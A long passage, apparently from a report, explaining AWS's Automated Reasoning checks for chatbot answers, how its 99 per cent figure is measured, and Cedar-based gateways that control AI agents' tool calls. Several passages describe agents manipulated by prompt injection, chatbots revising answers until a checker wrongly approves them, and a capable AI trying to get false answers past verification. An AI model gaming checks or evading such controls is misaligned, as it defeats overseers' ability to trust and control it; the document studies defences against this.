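A language model can misread a document, so AWS encourages customers to have a subject expert review the rules. The software first reports structural faults, such as contradictory rules and unused variables. The expert can then read the rules in English, translated by fixed templates because a language model might add its own mistakes. The expert can also trace each rule to its source passage, a feature AWS announced in *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026).

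Reading every rule gives the best assurance but can take a long time. In one of An and colleagues' tests, a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. AWS recommends that experts begin with scenarios, which are situations that the rules allow. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of a full-time employee who has worked for 3 months and is eligible for leave. If this shouldn't be possible, the expert rejects the scenario and explains why in English. The system then proposes a change to the rules, which the expert can accept or reject. Because the scenario comes directly from the rules, a mistranslated question cannot have caused the error.

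Experts can also write sample questions and answers and record the verdict that each should receive. These samples test the translation as well as the rules. The product has been able to write its own samples since November 2025, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). Since the update described in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), it can also work out how to change the rules so that they pass a customer's tests. This saves labour, but it makes the tests part of the specification. Rules that pass every test may still be wrong about an untested case, and a mistaken test could lead the system to make a correct rule wrong.

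An and colleagues describe a several-person-hour review of Ryanair's refund rules. The document begins with a general statement that passengers who do not travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund, then lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. A human reader understands that the exceptions override the general statement, but the language model turned the statement and the exceptions into separate rules. As a result, one rule required a refund for a passenger who was refused boarding, and another prohibited one.

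Adding another rule could not have fixed this, because in the logic the product uses, a new rule never cancels a conclusion that follows from the existing ones. Somebody has to rewrite the general rule to include its exceptions. Catala, a programming language for legal texts, avoids the problem by using a logic in which an exception can override a general rule.

Another difficulty was ambiguity in the document. Ryanair offers refunds when a departure is at least five hours late, but the wording leaves unclear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim one. Logic cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what the airline meant.

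### Translating the question and answer

When a chatbot answers a question, language models sort the text into premises, which are facts to assume, and claims, which are statements to test. Suppose an employee says she is full-time and has worked for 18 months, then asks whether she can take leave. The chatbot says yes. The premises are that `isFullTime` is true and `tenureMonths` is 18, and the claim is that `eligibleForLeave` is true.

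If this translation is wrong, the solver will check something other than what the text says. The product therefore has several language models translate the text independently; An and colleagues used three. A solver then checks whether the translations are equivalent, much as Zelkova does with two policies, so "at least 12" and "not less than 12" count as the same reading.

The confidence score for each pair of premises P and claim C is the proportion of translations that support the pair. A translation supports the pair if it implies "if P, then C" and does not contradict P. Without the second condition, a translation that contradicted P would support every claim, because it would make "if P, then C" true for any C. If two models translate the chatbot's answer to mean that the employee is eligible and one translates it to mean the opposite, the first reading scores 2/3 and the second scores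 1/3.

By default, An and colleagues required all three translations to agree. When they don't, the product reports an ambiguity and shows how the translations differ. Customers can lower the threshold, which gives them more definite verdicts but a greater risk of errors. Cook compares handling ambiguity to active listening. If one translation refers to a first-class ticket and another to a coach ticket, the chatbot can ask the user which they meant.

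Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because all the models may make the same mistake. If a badly described variable leads all three to translate "two years" as 2 months, the confidence score will still be a perfect 1.0. Cook says AWS claims 99 per cent accuracy rather than 100 because translation is uncertain.

### How the solver reaches a verdict

Let R stand for all the rules taken together. The solver tests two combinations of the rules, the premises and the claim:

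- If R ∧ P ∧ ¬C has no solution, the claim cannot be false, so the answer is valid.
- If R ∧ P ∧ C has no solution, the claim cannot be true, so the answer is invalid.

If both have solutions, the rules and premises leave the claim undetermined. AWS calls this verdict "satisfiable".

The solver also has to check that R ∧ P has a solution. If the premises contradict the rules, neither of the two combinations above has a solution, and the answer would count as both valid and invalid. The product tests for this first and labels such a case "impossible". This label would apply to a question from somebody who claims to be both full-time and part-time, and to the Ryanair passenger's question before the correction.

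AWS lists seven verdicts in its current documentation:

| Verdict | Meaning | What AWS suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises | Show the answer and keep a record of the supporting rules |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules and premises | Rewrite or block the answer |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Add the missing conditions, ask the user about them, or show the answer with a caveat |
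| Impossible | The premises or rules contradict one another | Ask the user to clarify, or correct the rules |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree too much | Ask the user to clarify, or improve the variables |
| Too complex | The text or rules exceed the product's capacity | Shorten the text or simplify the rules |
| No translations | Some or all of the text matches no variable | Add variables if the text is relevant |

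An answer may contain several claims, each with its own verdict. When customers run a test, the overall result is the worst of these verdicts. AWS ranks an ambiguous translation as worse than an invalid claim.

When the verdict is satisfiable, the solver gives one situation in which the claim is true and another in which it is false. An and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10 per cent, so a senior pays $35.75. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit, and a chatbot says that she doesn't have enough money. Two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged this answer correct.

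The solver found a cheaper way to pay. Visitors can buy park credit at 60 cents for each dollar of admission, although using it reduces the senior discount to 25 per cent. This raises the price before tax to $38.125, but the visitor can cover $15 of that with credit that costs her only $9. She spends $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax. The verdict was "satisfiable" rather than "invalid" because the rules leave open whether she buys credit, but the chatbot's answer is still wrong for someone deciding whether to visit the park.

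A developer can send this feedback to the chatbot, have it rewrite the answer and run the check again. An and colleagues found that this works well for satisfiable answers, which are often missing only a condition. It works less well when the translations disagree or the text matches no variable, because the problem is often in the rules. Each new attempt is also another chance for a wrong answer to pass the check because it was translated incorrectly.

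### A rule that only says "if"

Suppose a chatbot tells an employee, "You have worked 8 months full-time, so you are eligible." Most people who had read the handbook would call this false. The solver will also find it false only if the rules contain enough of the handbook's meaning.

Write F for "the employee is full-time", t for the number of months worked and E for "the employee is eligible". The rule from the handbook is

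(F ∧ t ≥ 12) ⇒ E

The premises are that F is true and t is 8, and the claim is E. Because 8 is less than 12, the "if" part of the rule is false. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the rule holds whether or not the employee is eligible. Both of the solver's combinations therefore have solutions, and the verdict is satisfiable. The rule makes some people eligible but excludes nobody, so the company could also give leave to anyone who has worked for six months without contradicting it.

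To exclude everyone else, the expert has to add an "only if" rule:

E ⇒ (F ∧ t ≥ 12)

If the employee were eligible, this rule would require at least 12 months' service, which contradicts the premise that t is 8. The rules, premises and claim can no longer all be true, so the verdict becomes "invalid". The verdict is not "impossible", because the rules and premises can still all be true if the employee is not eligible.

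| Months worked full-time | Rules | Can "eligible" be true? | Can "eligible" be false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | "If" only | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
| 8 | "If" and "only if" | No | Yes | Invalid |
| 18 | Either set | Yes | No | Valid |

People often assume the "only if" without noticing. An and colleagues did so in their instructions for the language models they compared with the product. They gave the example of a rule that employees with at least a year's service get parental leave, and called it invalid to tell somebody with 3 months' service that they qualify. Under the same paper's formal definitions, that answer would be satisfiable if this were the only rule. An expert can discover the missing rule by seeing the scenario in which an employee with 3 months' service is eligible.

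A rule can also get a threshold wrong. In an example from AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, a document requires "12+ months" of service, but the corrected rule requires more than 12. An employee with exactly 12 months qualifies under the document but not under the rule. Elsewhere on the page, AWS suggests a companion rule that makes full-time employees with 12 months or less ineligible. With both rules, the product would mark a correct answer to this employee as invalid. The solver could not detect the mistake because the two rules are consistent with each other.

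### Why Cook calls the specification the hardest part

Cook says getting the specification right is "by far" the hardest part of verification, even though the proofs can involve problems that no algorithm can always solve. His example is a requirement, found in compliance standards around the world, that all data at rest (roughly, data in storage) be encrypted.

Engineers have to define the requirement's terms before they can prove it. A toy cipher from a cereal box is encryption in some sense, so they have to specify which methods count. They also have to define "at rest". Cook imagines data that keeps circulating around the world's networks and never reaches a disk. If that data counts as at rest, the requirement probably doesn't hold, because the engineers' proof wasn't about such data. They would have to list the storage media or software interfaces they mean. Cook counts three or four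 such refinements for what he calls a very simple case.

Cook also recalls spending a lot of time on shuttle buses between office buildings, trying to get teams to agree on a specification. People may even dispute a counterexample. Cook says that if he shows three engineers a suspected bug, one will accept it and two will insist it could never happen. Often the only way to settle the dispute is to build a working attack.

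Traditionally, a specialist in formal methods worked through examples with an expert in the subject until neither could find another problem. Automated Reasoning checks use language models and a solver for much of the specialist's work. A human resources department can therefore formalise its rules without hiring a logician, but it still has to decide what the rules should mean. Cook thinks the encryption requirement is easier to formalise than the Family and Medical Leave Act because its scope is much smaller. If he is right, the product's customers face a harder version of the problem he finds hardest, and most of them have no training in logic.

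### What the checks do not cover

A verdict of "valid" applies only to the parts of the text that the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the rules accept a doctor's note and no variable records whether it is genuine, the check may find the statement valid. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but the developer has to notice this and act on it.

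The check also assumes that the premises are true. An employee who falsely says she has worked for 18 months can receive a valid answer that she is eligible, because the solver compares her statement with the rules, not with her employment record.

AWS lists several other limits:

- The checks do not detect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a text to manipulate a language model.
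- They ignore text that is unrelated to the rules, so they cannot tell whether an answer is off-topic.
- They support only US English.
- They need the complete answer, so a chatbot cannot display an answer word by word while they run.

An and colleagues report that checking each question and answer takes an average of 5 to 15 seconds, mainly because of the repeated translation. According to AWS's current documentation, a source document can have at most 50,000 characters, and customers have to split longer ones.

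According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the product returns its findings but does not block anything itself. The customer's software determines whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask a question. A company also cannot use AWS's central controls to impose these checks on all its teams, since AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* says they are excluded from organisation-wide enforcement.

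### Comparison with guaranteed safe AI

Automated Reasoning checks test an AI system's outputs and not its inner workings, so the same rules can check answers from any company's model. The design that Dalrymple and colleagues propose also tests outputs rather than inner workings, but it requires every output to pass the verifier. Automated Reasoning checks impose that requirement only if the customer's software enforces it.

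The specification is the set of rules and the requirement that answers follow from them. Language models write the rules, and people may audit them. If the audit is complete, this resembles level 5 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. However, the rules cover only limited properties, as at level 3, and customers don't have to review them.

Once the text is in logical form, the solver's verdict amounts to a formal proof, at level 9, and the product returns the relevant rules so that another program can confirm the verdict. The verifier is weaker at translating English into logic, because the only evidence that the two match comes from tests and from agreement among language models. Access policies did not have this weakness because their language has an exact meaning.

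Automated Reasoning checks have almost no world model. The variables describe an employee's circumstances, but not what she does after reading the answer, such as resigning from another job or turning down a promotion. The rules describe a policy document, not the effects of an AI system on the world. If the handbook is out of date or breaks the law, an answer that repeats it faithfully still counts as valid. The product can only prevent a chatbot from misinforming people about written rules.

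## What the 99 percent accuracy figure measures

AWS advertises Automated Reasoning checks with both an accuracy figure and a promise of proof. In its August 2025 release notice, AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance" in the same sentence. Cook used the figure in his February 2026 conversation with All Things Distributed, and AWS repeated it in a June 2026 notice, next to the phrase "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". AWS did not explain in either notice, or in the blog post that accompanied the release, how it had measured the figure.

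The closest published evidence comes from An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS. They aimed for at least 99 per cent on a measure they call soundness, and the product reached 99.4 per cent. On the same test, its accuracy in the ordinary sense was about 42 per cent.

### The published test

The test uses ConditionalQA, a public collection of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. An and colleagues took 391 questions and answers, based on 59 documents, and made faulty versions of correct answers by deleting a necessary condition, swapping yes and no, or merging contradictory conditions. This produced 563 examples, of which the product should approve 377 and refuse 186. The product generated its rules from the documents, and nobody corrected them. It then evaluated each example three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, because language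 models do not always give the same output.

Only a verdict of "valid" counted as approval. The product made these decisions at its default setting, which requires all three translations of an answer to agree:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Faulty answers | 10 | 548 |

These four numbers yield very different percentages:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
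|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 minus faulty answers approved ÷ all decisions | 99.4% |
| False-acceptance rate | Faulty answers approved ÷ all faulty answers | 1.8% |
| Precision | Correct answers approved ÷ all approvals | 94.4% |
| Recall | Correct answers approved ÷ all correct answers | 14.9% |
| Accuracy | Right decisions ÷ all decisions | 42% |

Refusing an answer never lowers the soundness score. A check that refused everything would score 100 per cent, and one that approved everything would score 67 per cent here, because two-thirds of the answers were correct. If a chatbot were wrong once in a hundred answers, approving everything would give a soundness of 99 per cent.

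An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they report recall beside it. They chose it after talking to customers who run chatbots across thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval. That is sensible for an operator, but someone reading an approved answer needs to know the precision, and about one approval in 18 was wrong. In the paper's first version, from November 2025, An and colleagues confused the two. They described soundness as the probability that content classified as valid really is valid, which is precision, but gave the formula for soundness. That version reported 99.2 per cent soundness and 92.6 per cent precision.

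Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions also do not establish that soundness is above 99 per cent. Even if all the decisions were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 98.9 to 99.7 per cent, and three runs of the same example are not independent. An and colleagues add that the mistakes in their edited answers may not resemble those real chatbots make. They have not published the extended test set, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly.

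Correcting the rules by hand seems to help. After the review of Ryanair's refund rules, recall on 62 test items rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. However, the reviewers had run some of these items while correcting the rules. The test also had only 18 faulty answers, so even with none approved, the true false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 15 per cent.

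### What 99 per cent could mean for 1,000 answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong (these numbers are invented). A check with a false-acceptance rate of 1 per cent and a recall of 15 per cent approves one of the wrong answers and 135 of the 900 right ones. Approval is then very reliable, since 135 of the 136 approved answers are correct. Refusal is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because 765 of the 864 refused answers are also correct.

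If the 1 per cent is a share of all 1,000 answers, as it is in a soundness figure of 99 per cent, ten wrong answers pass. Most customers would probably understand "99% accuracy" in a third way, as 990 correct verdicts out of 1,000.

| Meaning of "99 per cent" | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved | Right answers unconfirmed | Approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check refuses 99% of wrong answers (recall 15%) | 1 | 135 | 765 | 0.7% |
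| Soundness is 99% (recall 15%) | 10 | 135 | 765 | 6.9% |
| 99% of all verdicts are right (errors split equally) | 5 | 895 | 5 | 0.6% |

At the rates An and colleagues measured, about two wrong answers and 134 right ones would pass. Nearly 99 per cent of approvals would be correct, a higher share than in the published test because this imaginary chatbot makes fewer mistakes. The main drawback would still be the 864 or so answers without approval, which the company would have to rewrite, send to staff or show with a warning.

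Rewriting recovers some of them. On real company policies that people had corrected, three rounds of revision using the product's feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent. Approval is the product's own verdict, so the increase doesn't show how many of the newly approved answers were right.

### A sound solver in a fallible pipeline

A solver is sound if it reports that a set of formulas has no solution only when that is true. Soundness is a property of the solver's logic and has no error rate. The product also depends on translating the document, the question and the answer into formulas, and any of these translations can be wrong.

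Suppose a handbook gives leave to employees with a year's service unless they are on probation, and the language model leaves out the exception when translating the rule. The solver will correctly prove from the mistranslated rule that an employee on probation with a year's service is eligible. If the solver is sound, every wrong approval involves a mistranslation or a wrong label in the test. "Provable assurance" therefore describes only the solver's step, while a figure such as 99 per cent describes how often the whole process works, including the translation.

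The product translates each question and answer several times to catch such mistakes. In the published test, this reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169. Soundness rose from 98.4 to 99.4 per cent, and recall fell from 28.0 to 14.9 per cent. In the November 2025 version, wrong approvals fell from 22 to 13 and correct ones from 332 to 163. Precision fell from 93.8 to 92.6 per cent, a drop small enough to be chance. Soundness therefore improved in that version because the product approved half as many answers, not because its approvals became more reliable.

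Repeating the translation helps much less than it would if the translations failed independently. With a single translation, the product approved 4.8 per cent of the faulty answers. Three independent translations with that failure rate would all approve the same faulty answer only about once in 9,000 times. At that rate, the test's 558 chances would probably have produced no such case, but they produced ten.

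There are two likely reasons. First, language models learn from similar text, and a badly described variable can mislead all of them, as in the example of "two years" read as 2 months. Second, the product checks every translation against the same set of rules. If those rules lack the exception for probation, three perfect translations of the employee's question will all produce the same wrong verdict.

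An experiment at IBM suggests how much one faulty set of rules can matter. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, had a language model turn each policy into a logic program once. For each question, another model extracted the facts, and a solver worked out the answer. Their logic allows default rules with exceptions, which Amazon's does not. They compared this method with giving the same model the whole policy and asking for the answer directly.

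| Task | Questions | Accuracy with the solver, four models | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 300 | 61–100% | 1–38% |
| Income tax | 300 | 31% | 0–10% |
| Basketball transfers and salary limits | 216 | 36–50% | 12–39% |
| Workplace conduct | 300 | 93–97% | 95–96% |

On income tax, all four models scored exactly 31 per cent with the solver, although one was more than ten times the size of another. The most likely explanation is a gap in the logic program they shared, and Nair and colleagues say that some of their programs had known gaps. On workplace conduct, the solver did not consistently improve scores. Those rules are simple, and the language model still has to do the difficult part, which is judging whether a situation falls under them.

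### Checking the translations themselves

Disagreement between translations can be more informative than agreement. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026), who had earlier worked on PolicySummarizer, the tool for explaining access policies, used disagreement to find ambiguous requirements for a kidney dialysis machine. Their new system, VERIMED, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 requirements five times and used a solver to test whether the translations were equivalent. The translations were not equivalent for 12 of the requirements. One pair of requirements set air-detection limits for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200.

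VERIMED showed the language model the cases on which the translations differed and had it rewrite the requirements. Afterwards, all the translations agreed, but this does not show that the machine's designers would have chosen the same limit at 200. Hall and Eiers say they did not directly measure whether the logic matches what the requirements' writers intended, and they advise against using the results in safety-critical applications without expert review.

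Another method is round-trip translation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett turn a statement into logic, turn the logic back into English, and translate that English into logic again. A solver then compares the two formulas. Barrett works part-time at Amazon and co-wrote the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI. They tested the method on Texas laws about transport and about parks and wildlife, and say that agreement "provides evidence" of a faithful translation. It is not proof, because if the first translation drops an exception, the English made from it will lack the exception too, and the two formulas will still match.

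*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping language models out of the final check. Its system uses a hand-built grammar of English to work out the possible meanings of a sentence. "Every student read a book", for example, may mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same book. A solver tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of these meanings. If one matches, the system certifies the formula. If none matches and the search was complete, it rejects the formula. Otherwise it gives no verdict.

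Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on 2,000 long sentences, each paired with a formula. They had corrupted half of the formulas by making one change to each, and FOL-Proof judged all 2,000 pairs correctly. The best language model they used as a judge, a small one with 7 billion parameters, was right 74.4 per cent of the time because it accepted about half of the corrupted formulas. On translations that language models had produced, FOL-Proof agreed with the reference answers at least 99.7 per cent of the time on each of four benchmarks. Some of the disagreements involved meanings that the grammar permits but people rarely intend, such as taking "some dogs do not bark" to mean "no dogs bark".

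The system then passed a problem to a reasoning program only if it had certified every sentence. All the resulting answers were right, but it answered only 25.5, 56.7 and 70.2 per cent of the questions on three benchmarks. Like Amazon's product, it achieved reliability by leaving many questions unanswered. These benchmarks also use simple, regular English, and Clark and Katz had to adjust the system to each one's conventions. A refund policy with tables and cross-references would be much harder for such a grammar.

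### A second language model as the alternative

Many companies would otherwise have a second language model read the document and judge the chatbot's answer. A system that errs only in translation may well make fewer mistakes than that second model, even if it still makes some. An and colleagues compared the product with several alternatives on the same 1,689 decisions. These included language models acting as judges; SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between repeated answers; and LINC, an academic system that also translates English into logic.

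| Method | Soundness | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 99.4% | 94% | 15% | 42% | 10 |
| The same, two of three agree | 99.2% | 93% | 17% | 44% | 14 |
| The same, one translation | 98.4% | 92% | 28% | 50% | 27 |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 98.2% | 92% | 32% | 53% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 93% | 55% | 67% | 49 |
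| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 89% | 86% | 84% | 118 |
| LINC | 99.9% | 99% | 7% | 37% | 1 |

The product made a third as many wrong approvals as the three judges. LINC made even fewer, but it failed to translate the text in 696 cases, compared with 5 for Amazon's product.

The product also approved fewer unsupported answers when a language model kept rewriting answers until they passed. ConditionalQA includes 14 questions that the documents cannot answer. After up to ten rewrites, Automated Reasoning checks had approved an answer to one of them, the three judges to nine, and a single judge to all 14. The sample is small, but the result matters because a chatbot that revises its answers in response to a checker will tend to find wrong answers that the checker approves.

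A solver's verdict is also easier to investigate. It comes with the premises, the claim and the rules used, so an expert can find a mistranslation and correct it for every later question. A judge's written reasoning can be plausible and still wrong, as when two Claude models considered the park's credits and wrongly concluded that they would not help. Precise feedback can also help the answering model. On Hall and Eiers' 65 questions about the dialysis machine, a model that could retry without feedback reached 55.4 per cent accuracy. Telling it which requirements it had broken raised this to 80.0 per cent, and adding the solver's counterexample raised it to 98.5 per cent. The formal model that supplied the counterexamples also scored the answers, so any mistranslated requirement would have distorted both the feedback and the scores.

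The soundness column understates the case for the judge, because Sonnet 4.5 approved almost four times as many correct answers as Amazon's product at nearly the same precision. Some of the product's advantage may come from the rules rather than the solver. In the November 2025 version, An and colleagues gave three judges the machine-written rules in place of the original document. The judges approved 259 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, against 163 and 13 for the product, which gave them slightly higher precision and much higher recall.

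Two AWS employees, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025), used the rules in much the same way in *VERAFI*. They built an agent that answers questions about company accounts and can search filings, use a calculator and run Python code. They used Automated Reasoning checks to write more than 80 financial rules, such as the formula for return on assets, and put these into the agent's instructions. No solver checked the answers. A language model scored the agent's factual correctness at 90.4 per cent without the rules and 94.7 per cent with them. A simpler system that only searched the documents scored 52.4 per cent.

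Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent and its tools. Akinfaderin and Subramanian do not state how many questions they used, but the share of questions for which each search method found a relevant passage is always a multiple of 1/21. This suggests that the test had about 21 questions, so the rules would have improved the score by the equivalent of one answer. The result is weak evidence that formal rules make useful instructions, and it does not show how reliable proof is.

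The product makes most sense where a wrong approval does far more harm than an unnecessary referral and where experts have corrected the rules. A mortgage lender might accept extra referrals to avoid wrong approvals, but a shop answering routine questions probably would not. In Fortune (2025), Cook limits the method to domains where people can define which statements are true, such as eligibility for family leave. He would doubt a logical definition of a good song, or a tool that claimed to prove a home furnace will never break.

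### Whether a measured rate is a guarantee

A soundness of 99.4 per cent on a benchmark is the result of a standard set of tests, which is level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers, although the solver's own step reaches level 9. The figure is not a quantitative guarantee in their sense, because it proves nothing about untested inputs and puts no reliable limit on the probability of failure. AWS contrasts its guarantees with probabilistic testing, but a figure like 99 per cent can only come from testing.

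A customer could get closer to a guarantee by having experts check a random sample of approved answers from its own chatbot. If they found no errors among 300, the 95 per cent upper limit on the proportion of wrong approvals would be about 1 per cent. This limit would apply only while the questions, rules and language models stayed the same. It would fail if users began to look for wordings that the translators misread, just as statistics on a self-driving car may fail if other drivers change their behaviour. A highly capable AI system trying to get a false answer approved would be a more serious case of the same problem, and neither the benchmark nor the random sample would give an upper limit on how often it succeeded.

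Outsiders could also test the product, since Amazon sells it publicly and the original ConditionalQA questions are available. The results from An and colleagues and from Akinfaderin and Subramanian are not independent, because AWS employs most of the researchers. Hall and Eiers, Nair and colleagues, and Clark and Katz work elsewhere, but they tested their own systems. Their results support combining language models with solvers for rules that people can state precisely, but do not confirm Amazon's 99 per cent figure.

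## Rules for AI agents: Cedar, AgentCore Policy and Greenlight

An AI agent can do harm without a person acting on its output, because it sends tool calls to other software, and one wrong call may pay out money or delete a database. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) recommends that start-ups use formal logic both to check a model's answers and to control an agent's actions. AWS has developed its controls on agents' actions in stages. AgentCore Policy, announced in December 2025, checks each tool call separately. A language called Dogwood later let its rules refer to earlier calls. Greenlight, which AWS previewed on 1 December 2026, looks for harmful sequences of calls before the agent starts work.

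An AI agent's tool calls are easier to check than its written answers in one respect. A tool call names a tool and gives a value for each of its inputs, such as a refund of $150 on a certain order, so software can compare it directly with a rule. Automated Reasoning checks need language models to translate every answer into logic, and many of the checks' errors come from this translation. Checking a tool call skips that step, although somebody still has to turn the company's rules into logic.

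### Cedar and the role of Lean

AWS developed Cedar as an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. *AutoCedar* (2026) defines a Cedar policy as a finite set of rules, each of which permits or forbids something. A rule states which principals, actions and resources it applies to, and can add conditions after the words "when" and "unless". A shop might write this rule for an agent that handles refunds:

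```
permit (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when   { context.input.amount <= 200 }
unless { context.input.category == "gift_card" };
```

The rule permits refunds of up to $200, except on gift cards. A separate schema lists the actions and fields that rules may mention, so Cedar's validator can reject a rule with a misspelt field before anyone uses it.

Cedar combines its rules the same way AWS's older access policies do, and like them it has no loops. The Cedar Analysis tool uses an SMT solver to compare two versions of a policy, as Zelkova does.

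AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which this comparison corrects a natural mistake. A rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless they are limited editions. Somebody changes the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. Write q for the number of items and L for "limited edition":

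Old rule: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L

New rule: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)

The extra condition permits more orders, though it looks like a restriction, because it narrows an exception. Any limited-edition order of between 50 and 200 items satisfies the new rule but not the old one. AWS gives the example of an order of 73 items.

Cedar's developers built a mathematical model of the language in the proof assistant Lean and used it to prove properties that hold for every Cedar policy. For example, they proved that a matching forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) records that AWS also used Lean to verify the compiler, announced in June 2025, that turns Cedar policies into formulas. This matters because a solver's proof about a formula applies to the policy only if the two have the same meaning.

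The Lean proofs do not directly cover the program that makes decisions in production, which AWS wrote in Rust, a conventional programming language. The developers test whether that program agrees with the Lean model by running both on large numbers of random inputs and comparing the results.

### AgentCore Policy

AgentCore is AWS's platform for building and running AI agents. AWS announced AgentCore's Policy feature at re:Invent, its annual conference, according to VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore*. AWS made the feature generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

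Its design starts from the premise that security engineers should not trust the language model. A model can invent harmful actions, and attackers can manipulate it through prompt injection, so prompt instructions and safety training offer no firm protection. AWS also criticizes two common alternatives. Fixed workflows remove the flexibility that makes an agent useful, and requiring human approval for every step tires reviewers, who then stop looking closely.

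However, a language model cannot affect the outside world directly, because other software has to carry out its tool calls. AgentCore Policy controls these calls at a gateway, which applies the Cedar rules and blocks any call that no rule permits. The gateway also hides from the model any tools that the rules would always refuse.

Customers can write the rules in Cedar or describe them in English and have a language model translate them. The validator then checks the result against a schema generated from the tool descriptions. After that, the solver looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. In one of AWS's examples, a rule applies only to customers in both the gold and platinum tiers, because its author wrote "and" instead of "or".

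When the customer attaches the rules to a gateway, the solver examines them together. Suppose one rule allows refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but the second completely cancels the first. AWS rejects such a set and explains the problem. These checks are good at finding rules that nobody could have intended, but they cannot detect that a $2,000 limit should have been $200, because both limits make sense.

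The solver does this work in advance. While the agent is running, the gateway only has to evaluate the finished rules, which takes far less time than an Automated Reasoning check.

A rule's reliability also depends on where its facts come from. In AWS's example of a discount for platinum customers, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the language model cannot alter, while the number of items comes from the tool call that the model wrote. It matters little that the model writes the amount of a refund, because the tool will pay the amount in the call. It matters more in AWS's rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, because that date is also one of the call's inputs. If the model supplies the wrong date, the gateway will apply the rule correctly to the wrong date. A careful designer would take the date from the shop's own records.

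### Rules about earlier actions

Cedar evaluates each request on its own; *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) calls it "stateless by design". A limit of $200 per refund therefore permits any number of $200 refunds. Dogwood, which AWS released as open source in 2026, extends Cedar with rules that depend on what the agent has already done (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

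Dogwood draws on temporal logic, which deals with the order of events. Cook discusses its use for specifying agents' behaviour in Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails*. An example rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* lets an agent sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the past hour. Other rules can count an agent's actions or add up amounts, so a shop could cap the total refunded in an hour.

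The gateway keeps the history that these rules need. It records a call as completed only if the rules permitted it, so an approval request that the gateway refused cannot count as an approval. The history covers one session and goes back at most 24 hours, so a cap on refunds limits an agent's refunds within a session, not over its lifetime.

### How Greenlight works

AWS announced Greenlight at re:Invent in December 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). It extends the earlier products by helping customers write the rules and by analysing what the rules allow an agent to do over a series of calls.

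The process, as Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes it, has five steps:

1. Greenlight starts by denying the agent access to all tools and network destinations, and the customer chooses which connections to allow.
2. A language model drafts rules from material that the customer selects, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
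3. Automated reasoning flags rules that conflict and finds paths by which the agent could reach resources outside its approved access.
4. The customer's staff see which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed rule would block, and decide whether to accept it.
5. Greenlight deploys the approved rules to an AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source enclosure for running agents, where the agent can neither change nor avoid them.

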